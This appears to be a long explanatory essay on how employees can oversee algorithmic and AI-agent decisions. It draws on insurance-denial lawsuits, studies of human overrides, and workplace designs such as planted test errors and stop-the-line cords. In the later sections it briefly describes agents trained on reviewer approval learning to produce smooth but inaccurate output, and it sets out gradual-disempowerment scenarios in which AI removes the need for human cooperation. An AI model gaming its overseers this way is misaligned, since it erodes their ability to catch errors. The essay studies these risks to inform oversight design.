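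The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for permission to sue on behalf of all affected customers, and set a trial-ready date of 6 December 2027. At a hearing in September, the court (2026) extended one deadline and told both sides to propose new dates for others, so the timetable may slip.

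In the Cigna case, the plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its doctors did decide, because they used PxDx. The judge rejected this argument in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025). He ruled that the plans' plain language cannot be read to let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly cannot oversee the algorithm.

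At that stage the judge had to treat the customers' allegations as true, so he did not find that Cigna had worked this way. Cigna also showed that the claims of three of the six plaintiffs had never gone through PxDx, and the judge dismissed those plaintiffs' complaints about PxDx. Cigna (2025) denied in its formal answer that PxDx is an algorithm. In the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, the two sides proposed arguing between October 2026 and March 2027 over whether the case can cover other customers. The trial date was 30 November 2027. As of the latest of these filings, neither court had decided whether the company broke its promises.

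### Who takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones*, by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), compares the people who work with automated systems to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system may absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system's reputation. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent a signal to close a valve, but the operators thought it meant the valve was closed. They received much of the blame, although the panel was misleading. Elish worked from a few well-known accidents, so she identifies a danger but doesn't measure how common it is.

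Lynch was in a similar position at naviHealth. Some patients' relatives screamed at her when payment ended, and she told them she was only a messenger and that a doctor made the final decision.

Taking the blame for a machine's errors may lead employees to check it more carefully, but they have less reason to do so if their employer punishes a mistaken override more severely than a mistaken approval. Suppose the insurer's handler thinks there is a 60% chance that the agent is wrong to refuse the burst pipe claim. If she wrongly reverses the refusal, she alone is to blame, and her penalty is 10 points. If she wrongly lets it stand, she can point to the agent, and her penalty is 2 points. Her expected penalty is therefore 4 points for reversing the refusal and 1.2 for letting it stand, even though she thinks the agent is probably wrong.

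Expected blame if she reverses the refusal: 0.4 × 10 = 4

Expected blame if she lets it stand: 0.6 × 2 = 1.2

She stays quiet although she thinks the agent is probably wrong. With these figures, reversing its decision is the safer choice for her only if she is more than 83% sure that it is wrong. If the insurer blamed her equally for wrongly reversing a decision and for wrongly accepting one, the threshold would be 50%.

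### Nobody who will act

Researchers use the term employee voice for speaking up at work about problems or possible improvements. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, and 85% said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. Many feared damaging a relationship or their own reputation, and some thought that speaking up would make no difference. The fear about reputation has some basis, as *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (Ethan Burris, 2012) found that managers tended to rate employees who challenged existing practice as worse performers than those who spoke up in support of it.

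In 2021, some naviHealth employees complained in internal messages that a doctor kept overturning their recommendations, and that the company was ending payment for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that the doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing" and told them to keep documenting their cases. A senior manager later told STAT that the company had not been aware of the complaints. If so, the complaints went no further than the supervisor. Gaube and colleagues count communication channels between front-line and senior staff as part of the oversight system, along with the time people have to review results.

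Nurses also report difficulty questioning machine decisions. In *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, the Associated Press (2025) describes how a hospital computer in Nevada flagged a patient of Adam Hart, an emergency nurse, for possible sepsis. The protocol called for a large dose of fluids, but Hart realised the patient was on dialysis and so much fluid could be dangerous. His supervising nurse told him to follow the protocol anyway, and the treatment changed only after a doctor who happened to be nearby stepped in.

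National Nurses United, an American union, surveyed 1,042 nurses in 2023. About a quarter said an algorithm had prompted them to make choices they thought were against patients' interests. Of those nurses, 17% could override it themselves, 34% needed permission from a doctor or supervisor, and 31% could not override it. The union campaigns on this issue and its respondents may have had stronger views than other nurses, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

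Employees seem to find it much easier to disagree with a machine when they don't need anyone's permission. In *Generative AI at Work*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers who could edit or ignore the replies an AI system suggested during online chats. On average, the workers followed fewer than half of the suggestions. They did not have to persuade a supervisor first, though ignoring a suggested sentence is a much smaller step than reversing a refused claim.

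### The employer's case for targets

Employers have good reasons to be wary when employees disagree with a machine decision without explaining why. Ross and Herman report that nursing homes made large profits for decades by keeping patients as long as possible, sometimes billing Medicare for unnecessary care. Longer stays also expose patients to infections, and most people would rather be at home. A case manager who has got to know a family might extend a stay out of sympathy rather than medical need, and a doctor reading the request may be unable to tell the difference. At the fictional insurer, a handler could reverse refusals for her friends, or delay simple claims by rechecking all of them.

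Suppose two handlers are randomly assigned similar claims, and over a year one reverses 2% of the agent's refusals while the other reverses 12%. The insurer should want to know why. The first may be missing the agent's errors, the second may be too generous, or both may be wrong in different cases. A target of no more than 3% would make the second handler behave like the first without establishing which of them was right. The insurer would also learn less about the agent's accuracy, because handlers who are afraid to disagree may accept decisions they think are wrong.

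The insurer could instead have an experienced colleague recheck a random sample of both handlers' cases, including those they did not challenge. This takes skilled employees' time, which Cigna's process was designed to save.

### What a firm's records would show

| Record | If employees really question decisions | If they only approve them |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Longer for difficult or unusual cases | Short and nearly the same for every case |
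| Challenges | More common for the types of case the agent gets wrong | Very rare, or always close to a target |
| Reasons | Refer to evidence in the file | Missing, or copied from a standard list |
| Replies | Someone answers, and some challenges change the agent's instructions | Complaints stop with a supervisor |
| Careers | Frequent challengers who are usually right do as well as their colleagues | They get worse ratings or leave sooner |

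A firm cannot judge its staff only by how often they challenge the agent's decisions. In a study of hospital nursing units, Amy Edmondson (1996) found that better-led units recorded more medication errors, apparently because nurses there were more willing to report them. Few challenges could mean that the agent is accurate or that employees are afraid to speak up. Rechecking a random sample of decisions would help show which explanation is right. If employees challenged 2 of 1,000 decisions and the recheck found 50 errors, the firm could not attribute the low number of challenges to the agent's accuracy.

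Customers' appeals are no substitute for having employees review the files. ProPublica reported that, after the Cigna story, a congressional committee asked the company how many claims each medical director had refused and how often appeals succeeded. Such figures are useful, but people who appeal are not typical. Social media posts have claimed that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) explains that this figure comes from the plaintiffs' allegation that about 90% of appealed refusals were reversed, while only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 refusals, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The patients with the strongest cases were probably the most likely to appeal, so the reversal rate is little guide to how many of the other 9,980 refusals were wrong. To find that out, somebody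 at the company would have had to read the files.

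## Do human overrides make decisions better?

Suppose the insurer's claims handlers now have time to read the files, can see the agent's reasons, and run no special risk when they disagree, so they reverse every decision they think is wrong. Customers benefit only if the handlers are right more often than the agent when the two disagree. In several large studies of such disagreements, people were usually wrong.

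### The case for following the machine

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that recruited for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Half of new workers left within 99 days, although the firms had paid to train them. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, and let managers decide how much weight to give it. People hired after testing began stayed about 25% longer, so the test contained useful information.

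Managers still often hired against the test's ratings. Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one did. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. Among managers at the same location, those with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6–7% less time. This held when the researchers also controlled for the mix of applicants. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made more exceptions should have hired better people.

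The firms' data did not include job offers, so in some apparent exceptions, every green applicant may have turned the job down. However, the pattern held when Hoffman and colleagues looked only at months with at least as many green applicants as hires. Better-rated people whom managers hired later from the same pool also stayed 12–14% longer than the red applicants hired earlier as exceptions. At the firms that measured output, the exceptions did not seem to bring in faster workers.

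These managers generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. The jobs were also simple. Hoffman and colleagues cite research in which expert reviewers of scientific proposals noticed things that CVs and similar measures did not show.

Yet experts can override badly too. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines judges in a large American city who decided whether to release defendants before trial. An algorithm predicted which defendants would miss court or commit a new offence, and recommended whom to release. Some judges are more lenient than others, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, for example, the researchers asked what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the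 lowest risk scores.

Angelova and colleagues studied judges who could override an algorithm when deciding whether to release defendants. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. On average, overrides raised the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so the researchers estimated this from judges who released more people with similar scores. That comparison is reasonable because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random.

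Laboratory experiments also show a loss. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments that measured how well people and AI systems did alone and together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, meaning a gap of 0.64 standard deviations between the averages), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The loss was larger where the AI was better alone (g = −0.54), but working together produced a gain where people were better alone (g = +0.46).

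Most of those AI systems were not generative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis in October 2026 with 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (−0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons with people alone also allowed a comparison with the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some numbers may be wrong. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed papers, and peer review takes time, so many of the models were probably weaker than those firms use now. With better models, people working with AI could fall further behind the better of the two, since people would more often be the weaker partner.

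People in these experiments may have had too little chance to improve. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 result and found that most of the studies left out features that help people learn, such as telling them whether their decisions had been right. The studies that gave this feedback had somewhat better results. Explanations from the AI were associated with a gain when people also got feedback, and with a loss when they did not. A claims handler who never hears how a disputed claim ended has the same difficulty learning when to trust the agent's reasons.

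Reading a model's reasons can also lead people to worse decisions. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), participants' accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5% after they read a language model's analysis, yet all but one of the models did some harm. The participants' written explanations suggest that some changed their decisions because the analysis made one detail or one bad outcome stand out.

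### What people know that the machine does not

One judge in ten did better than the algorithm when overriding it. These judges had about as many years of experience as the others, and they overrode the algorithm about as often and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The main difference seems to be how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less accurate judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also became more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing that someone else had committed a violent offence while on release.

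Judges may also face a worse algorithm. Ben-Michael, Greiner and Huang (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used a randomised trial to test another pretrial risk score. Seeing the score did not make the judge's bail decisions more accurate, but following the score alone would generally have produced worse decisions than the judge's own. Evidence that judges override badly in one city is therefore a poor guide for a different court with different software.

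People can add the most when they have evidence that the machine has not used. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats an AI's recommendation as independent of her own judgment, even though both rely partly on the same evidence, so she counts the shared evidence twice. If the overlap is large enough, the model implies that the employer should leave the whole decision either to her or to the AI, rather than give her the AI's advice. At the insurer, a handler may get new evidence by phoning the customer, but not by only rereading the agent's file.

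Child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had extra evidence of this kind when their software went wrong. They answered calls about possible abuse or neglect and decided which cases to investigate. From August 2016 they also saw a risk score from 1 to 20, but a technical fault corrupted some of the data behind the scores, often replacing values with zeros. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later worked out the correct scores and compared them with the staff's decisions.

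The staff were good at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. Among the families they visited, investigators then offered services to more than half of those whose scores had been too low and to 15% of the others, which suggests that the staff had chosen well.

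Staff had more trouble with scores that were too high. The software marked the cases with the highest risk scores for investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop one. They investigated 66% of all marked cases and 57% of those marked by mistake, which shows some resistance to wrong scores. Some of the cases they investigated after a mistaken mark may have deserved it for reasons that the score did not cover.

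De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the staff could still look up the original records and had learned to make these decisions before the score existed. The study is better evidence that people can notice faulty data than that they can improve on software that works properly.

Evidence from retail suggests that human overrides work better where the machine has less data. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, tested letting merchants at a car-parts retailer override a data-driven tool. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, but they raised it for products whose sales were still growing and lowered it for mature and declining ones. A likely reason is that a newer product has a short sales history, so a merchant who knows the trade may know things that the tool's data doesn't show. The insurer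 might similarly get more from its handlers' overrides on fires in home batteries, which are fairly new, than on burst pipes, for which the agent has data from thousands of claims.

### The break-even error rate

Whether overriding improves accuracy depends on how often the machine is wrong and how well people choose which decisions to reverse. Let *e* be the share of the machine's decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that a worker catches and reverses, and *f* the share of correct decisions that she reverses by mistake. Assume that every override reverses the outcome, so it turns a wrong decision into a right one or a right one into a wrong one. Her net gain per 1,000 decisions is then

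1,000 × [c × e − f × (1 − e)]

Suppose she catches 60% of errors and wrongly reverses 2% of correct decisions.

Machine wrong 5% of the time: 30 − 19 = +11 decisions

Machine wrong 2% of the time: 12 − 19.6 = −7.6 decisions

She is equally skilled in both cases. With the better machine, she has fewer errors to catch and slightly more correct decisions to spoil. She breaks even when the two effects cancel out:

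c × e = f × (1 − e), so e = f ÷ (c + f) = 0.02 ÷ 0.62 = 3.2%

An employer could also check whether more than half of the overrides are right, in which case they improve accuracy. In the example, 61% are right (30 out of 49) when the machine is wrong 5% of the time, but only 38% (12 out of 31.6) when it is wrong 2% of the time.

This calculation assumes that a missed error and a wrong reversal are equally harmful. If a missed error is *k* times as harmful, overriding does more good than harm when k × c × e is greater than f × (1 − e). With *k* at 5, the break-even error rate falls from 3.2% to about 0.7%.

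| Machine's error rate | Errors corrected per 1,000 | Correct decisions spoiled per 1,000 | Net gain if both mistakes cost the same | Net gain if a missed error costs five times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 | 19 | +11 | +131 |
| 2% | 12 | 19.6 | −7.6 | +40.4 |
| 0.5% | 3 | 19.9 | −16.9 | −4.9 |

The last column counts in units of one wrong reversal. None of the figures include the worker's time.

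The right value of *k* depends on whose losses are counted. A customer with a flooded house would set it much higher than an insurer that looked only at its own losses. That insurer could conclude in good faith that overrides make its decisions worse, even though they make its customers better off.

Some missed errors are also very expensive. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention automatic pricing that listed a textbook at $23 million, and a failure that put thousands of products on sale for £0.01 and cost many small sellers up to £100,000. Almost anyone would recognise these prices as mistakes, so a person could catch nearly all such errors without overriding many correct decisions.

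The values of *c* and *f* can differ greatly between tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues describe research in which people used AI to detect fake hotel reviews and to identify birds. The AI alone was right 73% of the time in both tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI | Net effect of people's changes per 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | −4 |
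| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +17 |

The AI made the same number of errors in each task, so the difference came from the people. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

Overriding the agent more readily does not by itself improve decisions. A handler who becomes suspicious of the agent might catch 80% of its errors instead of 60%, but wrongly reverse 8% of its correct decisions instead of 2%. If the agent is wrong 5% of the time, her overrides go from adding a net 11 correct decisions per 1,000 to removing a net 36.

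A second opinion may help more. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) analyses an arrangement in which a person and an AI decide separately, and a second person settles any disagreement. Suppose the insurer reverses a decision only if two handlers agree, and each handler alone catches 60% of errors and wrongly reverses 2% of correct decisions. If their judgements are independent, together they catch 36% of errors and wrongly reverse 0.04% of correct decisions.

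Machine wrong 2% of the time: 7.2 − 0.4 = +6.8 decisions

The second handler would need to read only about 32 of every 1,000 files, and a loss of 7.6 decisions would become a gain of 6.8. The real benefit would be smaller, because two handlers with the same training will often misread the same claim.

### Refusing an unlawful instruction

Judging overrides by how many decisions are accurate assumes that the employer's goal is the right one. Suppose the insurer's managers tell the agent to refuse every burst-pipe claim above $10,000 the first time, whatever the policy says, because few customers appeal. The managers would count a handler's reversal of any of these refusals as a mistake, even when the policy covers the claim.

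Before the managers had the agent, they would have needed the handlers to carry out this instruction, and any handler could have refused or told the regulator. Now the managers need only the engineer who configures the agent.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a similar argument about whole societies. They think economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because both need human work to function. Workers can strike, officials use their judgement when they apply the law, and soldiers and police officers can refuse orders. If AI does this work, those in charge need less cooperation from everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to cause this even if nobody tries to seize power, because companies that insist on strict human oversight may lose out to rivals that do not.

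The researchers compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxing their citizens and so can give them less attention. The comparison makes it plausible that people are protected when others depend on them, but it gives little evidence of how far AI will reduce that dependence. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* notes that the paper describes a scenario and gives no probability or timetable. It also summarises an April 2026 report on more than 20 companies by a working group at MIT, which found workers supervising automated systems more and doing less manual operation. People remain in place under that arrangement, but whether they could stop an unlawful instruction depends on what their employers let them see and do.

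Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios show society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He argues that they include feedback that worsens the danger but omit feedback that would slow it down, such as people organising against the technology. The insurer's handlers might strike when they learn that an agent will take over their decisions. They would have much more leverage before the change than after, so his objection is strongest where people see the change coming.

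Another critic, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, finds the argument most convincing when it relies either on AI systems that pursue the wrong goals or on a few people gaining most of the power. Much of the concern about workplaces applies even to this narrower argument, because an employer whose agents obey every instruction still gains power over customers and staff.

AI agents might refuse some requests themselves. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that Anthropic wants its model to have. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes a passage in which Claude is instructed to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself", just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters or an employee might refuse to break antitrust law. An agent also has no wages to lose, so a manager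 cannot threaten it with dismissal.

But a rule about large claims may look like ordinary company policy rather than an illegitimate grab for power, and a firm that dislikes one model's refusals can try another. Copies of a model are also likely to respond alike. Suppose each of ten handlers has a 20% chance of refusing an unlawful instruction, independently of the others. The chance that at least one refuses is 89%:

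1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89

If ten copies of an agent always make the same choice, and that choice has a 20% chance of being a refusal, the chance that at least one copy refuses is still 20%. People also influence each other, and everyone on a frightened team may stay silent, so the real difference between people and agents would be smaller than if people decided independently.

One refusal may also achieve very little. Staff objected to Robodebt from the start, but it still ran for years. Employees with the power to refuse bad instructions can also use it to refuse good ones, out of prejudice or to make their own work easier.

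Even so, handlers' ability to refuse unlawful instructions could justify some loss of accuracy. Suppose the insurer decides 100,000 claims a year, and the handlers' overrides add a net 760 wrong decisions. Suppose also that once in ten years, managers give an unlawful instruction that would wrongly deny 20,000 claims, and the handlers stop half of those denials. They would prevent an average of 1,000 wrong denials a year, more than the 760 wrong decisions they add. The frequency of such instructions and the handlers' success rate are both guesses, and a small change in either could reverse the result.

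The insurer might not have to accept the 760 extra mistakes. It could stop handlers from reversing routine decisions on their own, but let any of them pause a group of claims while someone independent of the managers checks whether the instruction behind the decisions is lawful. The handlers would still need to read enough files to notice that the agent was refusing every large burst-pipe claim.

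## Job designs that keep people able to intervene

Employees can catch an agent's mistakes only if their employer gives them practice, time and a safe way to stop the agent. Most job designs that provide these are older than AI agents and come from factories, cockpits and airport security. Mitchell and colleagues collected more than twenty for use with agents. Some make people think before they accept an output, and others limit which actions need approval. The rest cover training, work schedules, the reviewer's role and the monitoring of reviewers.

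They think firms need these designs because "oversight degrades the overseer". They add that this could make the agents worse, because developers often train models on people's approval. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may teach an agent to write smooth summaries rather than accurate ones, and the next reviewer will find errors harder to see.

Some object that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine leaves the user to act on what it finds, whereas an agent acts on its own while the user tries to follow. They partly agree with those who expect better logs and explanations to solve the problem, but point out that a tired person makes poor use of even a good log. Others think that well-aligned agents will not need overseers. The reply is that nobody has shown this yet, and that developers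 who train agents on human approval rely on the judgement that overseeing may wear down.

The reply about adaptation is the weakest. It rests largely on users' own accounts and a study of brain activity in people writing essays, and the Norwegian colonoscopy trial found no clear loss of skill. But most of the designs would still be useful if overseers became less attentive without losing skill.

Mitchell and colleagues tested none of the designs themselves. They propose two new ones, which are to track whether reviewers ask for more evidence when the stakes rise and whether an agent's writing becomes easier to skim as its reviewer tires. For the others, they cite earlier research. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that studies of how people oversee AI in real workplaces are only beginning.

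### Designs that help people notice errors

The most direct way to keep a skill is to keep using it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people regularly do the underlying task without AI, or rotate between assisted and unassisted work. Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy (1996) tested a version of this in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*. Volunteers in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel while automation handled the engine gauges, and at first they were poor at detecting its failures. Some then took over the gauges for ten minutes, and after handing the task back they detected significantly more failures than people whose gauges had stayed automated throughout. A short spell of manual work can therefore revive attention, but the experiment was too brief to show whether practice preserves skill over years.

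Rotation tends to fade unless somebody defends it. *Stability and Change at NUMMI* (Adler, Goldoftas and Levine, 1997) describes a California car plant that Toyota and General Motors owned jointly. Workers there learned each other's jobs in teams of four to six, and the union contract provided for rotation during the day. By the mid-1990s, workers complained that rotation was being limited by absences, too little cross-training and colleagues who held on to easier jobs. Managers also cut rotation on the truck line, where they thought it cost more and was less important. At the fictitious insurer, unaided practice would be as easy to drop, since nobody would notice the effect of skipping it for a month.

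Practice can also serve as a check on the agent if the handler records her own decision before seeing the agent's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two similar designs with 199 people online. Participants picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used a "cognitive forcing" design, meant to make them think first. They decided before seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click to see it.

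| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think made them less likely to follow bad advice, but on meals where the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people who had no AI. It also did not improve their overall performance, because they seem to have lost about as much on meals where the AI was right as they gained on meals where it was wrong. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment is no basis for preferring deciding first over simply waiting.

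Buçinca and colleagues also report, on mixed evidence, that people disliked the designs that helped them most. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked or trusted a system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. But average preference ratings for the forcing designs were not significantly lower.

At the insurer, deciding first means assessing the whole claim, so handlers could do it only for a sample. Answering a short question about the agent's plan would take less time. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Asking them about the assumptions behind the plan reduced overreliance the most, without making the work more mentally demanding. Participants thought it was more helpful to be asked what would happen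 if one step changed, so staff who could choose their own question might pick the less effective one. Asking both questions may have been no better than asking one. A handler might be asked, "What has the agent assumed about how long this pipe was leaking?"

Neither design does much about errors so rare that people stop looking for them. Airports deal with this by projecting stored images of guns, knives and bombs onto X-rays of real bags. Screeners then see threats more often and find out straight away whether they missed one. Under European Union rules, screeners who miss too many must retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

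Threat image projection, which plants fake threats in X-ray images of baggage, depends on convincing fakes. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that screeners at one European airport detected 88% of the planted threats. They then asked 51 screeners to rate the realism of 600 of the images. About a third showed something implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for loose items in trays and 8% for bags. If screeners learn to recognise fakes, the 88% figure will overstate how many real weapons they would find. The study did not test whether planting fake threats helps screeners catch real ones.

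The insurer could make its planted errors realistic by copying mistakes the agent had made, as long as it removed any planted errors that handlers missed. It should also test handlers on unusual but correct decisions, because a handler who reversed every decision would catch every planted error.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar test for AI developers, which would count the planted flaws that both the monitoring software and the staff miss. The combined result can hide weak human review. Suppose the insurer plants 100 errors, a second AI system flags 80, and handlers catch 5 of the other 20. Together they catch 85%, but the handlers catch only a quarter of what the software misses, and they are the only protection if the software fails.

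Planting errors is also a way of monitoring employees. Mitchell and colleagues also list tracking how long employees spend on each review and how often they disagree with the agent. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, that managers could reuse the data to rate people, and that staff may change how they work to improve their scores. For example, a handler who knows that her manager tracks review time can leave a file open without reading it. Reporting results for the whole team, and using individual results only to offer training, would reduce the pressure, but handlers would have to trust their managers to keep to these limits.

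### Designs that help people question decisions

A handler who suspects a mistake needs time to pursue it. Gaube and colleagues argue that oversight does not happen by itself, so employers must assign people to it, train them and set aside hours for it. Their argument comes from a framework rather than a trial, but reviews can become very short without such hours, as at Cigna, where reviewers reportedly spent 1.2 seconds per claim. The time is protected only if it does not count against a handler's output target. Managers will be most tempted to take it back in busy weeks, when more decisions go out and handlers may be most rushed.

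Reading an agent's log does not always help people catch its mistakes. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of 12 people each with a web-browsing agent. In the first, participants got only one of nine pizza orders wrong, but they miscalculated the savings from annual aquarium passes in ten of twelve attempts. One person believed a log entry saying the agent had put three items in the shopping cart, when the cart held two.

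For the last study, the researchers built a display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. The study had only 12 participants, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Across the studies, people often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. The insurer's log should therefore link each statement to the policy clause, photograph or plumber's letter behind it, so that a handler can check the evidence instead of judging how sensible the agent sounds.

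Reviewers may also keep quiet because they gain from approving. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody review an output they benefit from, and that employers drop targets that discourage scrutiny. Good evidence for this comes from outside AI, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues studied factories in Gujarat, India, which normally chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. In a randomised trial, the researchers assigned some factories an auditor at random, paid the auditors from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they audited polluted less.

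The trial changed several things at once, so it does not show what independence would achieve without the rechecks. For the insurer, independence would mean that no reviewer earns a bonus for closing claims quickly and that the engineer who wrote the agent's instructions does not judge complaints about them. Reviewers who are too far removed from the work may not understand it, so the insurer would still need experienced claims staff in the role.

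### Designs that make overrides work

Toyota's assembly workers have a cord to pull when they notice a problem. The team leader then gets time to fix it before the line stops, according to a reply to a reader below Toyota's article *Andon*, though the article itself describes the cord as halting production automatically. At the California plant, the line stopped if the worker and the leader could not solve the problem within 60 seconds. Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can't Stop the Whole Factory* (2026), by the consultant Mark Graban, adds that the line runs to the end of the current job before it stops, so nobody has to break off halfway through a task, which could cause new mistakes. Small stocks of cars between sections also keep one stop from immediately spreading through the factory.

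Toyota's managers worried that workers would misuse the cord. Kan Higashi, the plant's second president, recalled "heavy arguments" about whether American workers would pull it "just to get a rest". Nearly all the first production workers had come from the GM plant that used to occupy the site, one of GM's worst. Within two years, they were 40% more productive than workers at a typical GM assembly plant. The cord evidently did not ruin output, but nobody can say how much it helped, because Toyota also brought more training, greater job security and a new production system.

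The expensive part of the design is having someone ready to help when a worker pulls the cord. The plant had a leader for each small team, paid an extra 50 cents an hour at first. Leaders had no supervisory powers, which probably made it easier to ask them for help. This matters because, as Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) explains, pulling the cord immediately lights a lamp with the worker's station number on it, whereas nobody may ever trace a missed defect back to her. If the person who comes is irritated by a false alarm, the worker may not pull the cord again.

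In a BBC report, *The triumph of lean production*, Schifferes (2007) wrote that workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord 2,000 times a week. According to Lean Blog, workers at a new Ford truck plant with similar cords pulled theirs twice a week. Ford had created team leaders to respond, but its finance department compared the plant with one that had no team leaders and warned that the role might be cut. The plants no doubt differed in other ways, but it is hard to believe that Ford had only a thousandth as many problems as Toyota.

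What happens when nobody answers a warning also matters. At Toyota, an unsolved problem stops the line. Graban has seen a hospital's "stop the line" scheme that sent staff to an email inbox or a phone line that sometimes went to voicemail, so the work could carry on while a warning went unanswered. The insurer could copy Toyota by letting any handler pause a type of refusal, such as those for burst pipes. The agent would hold the letters until a specialist had looked at the problem with the handler. If the specialist was too busy, customers would wait longer for a decision, but no wrong refusals of that type would go out in the meantime.

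Airlines found that people also need training to speak up and to listen. In December 1978, a United Airlines crew circled near Portland, Oregon, while the captain dealt with a landing-gear problem. The plane ran out of fuel and ten people died. Investigators concluded that the captain had not monitored the fuel properly, and that the other two crew members had failed either to grasp the danger or to get their concern across. Airlines later developed crew resource management, which trains junior crew to state a concern plainly and repeat it if necessary, and trains captains to invite concerns and answer them.

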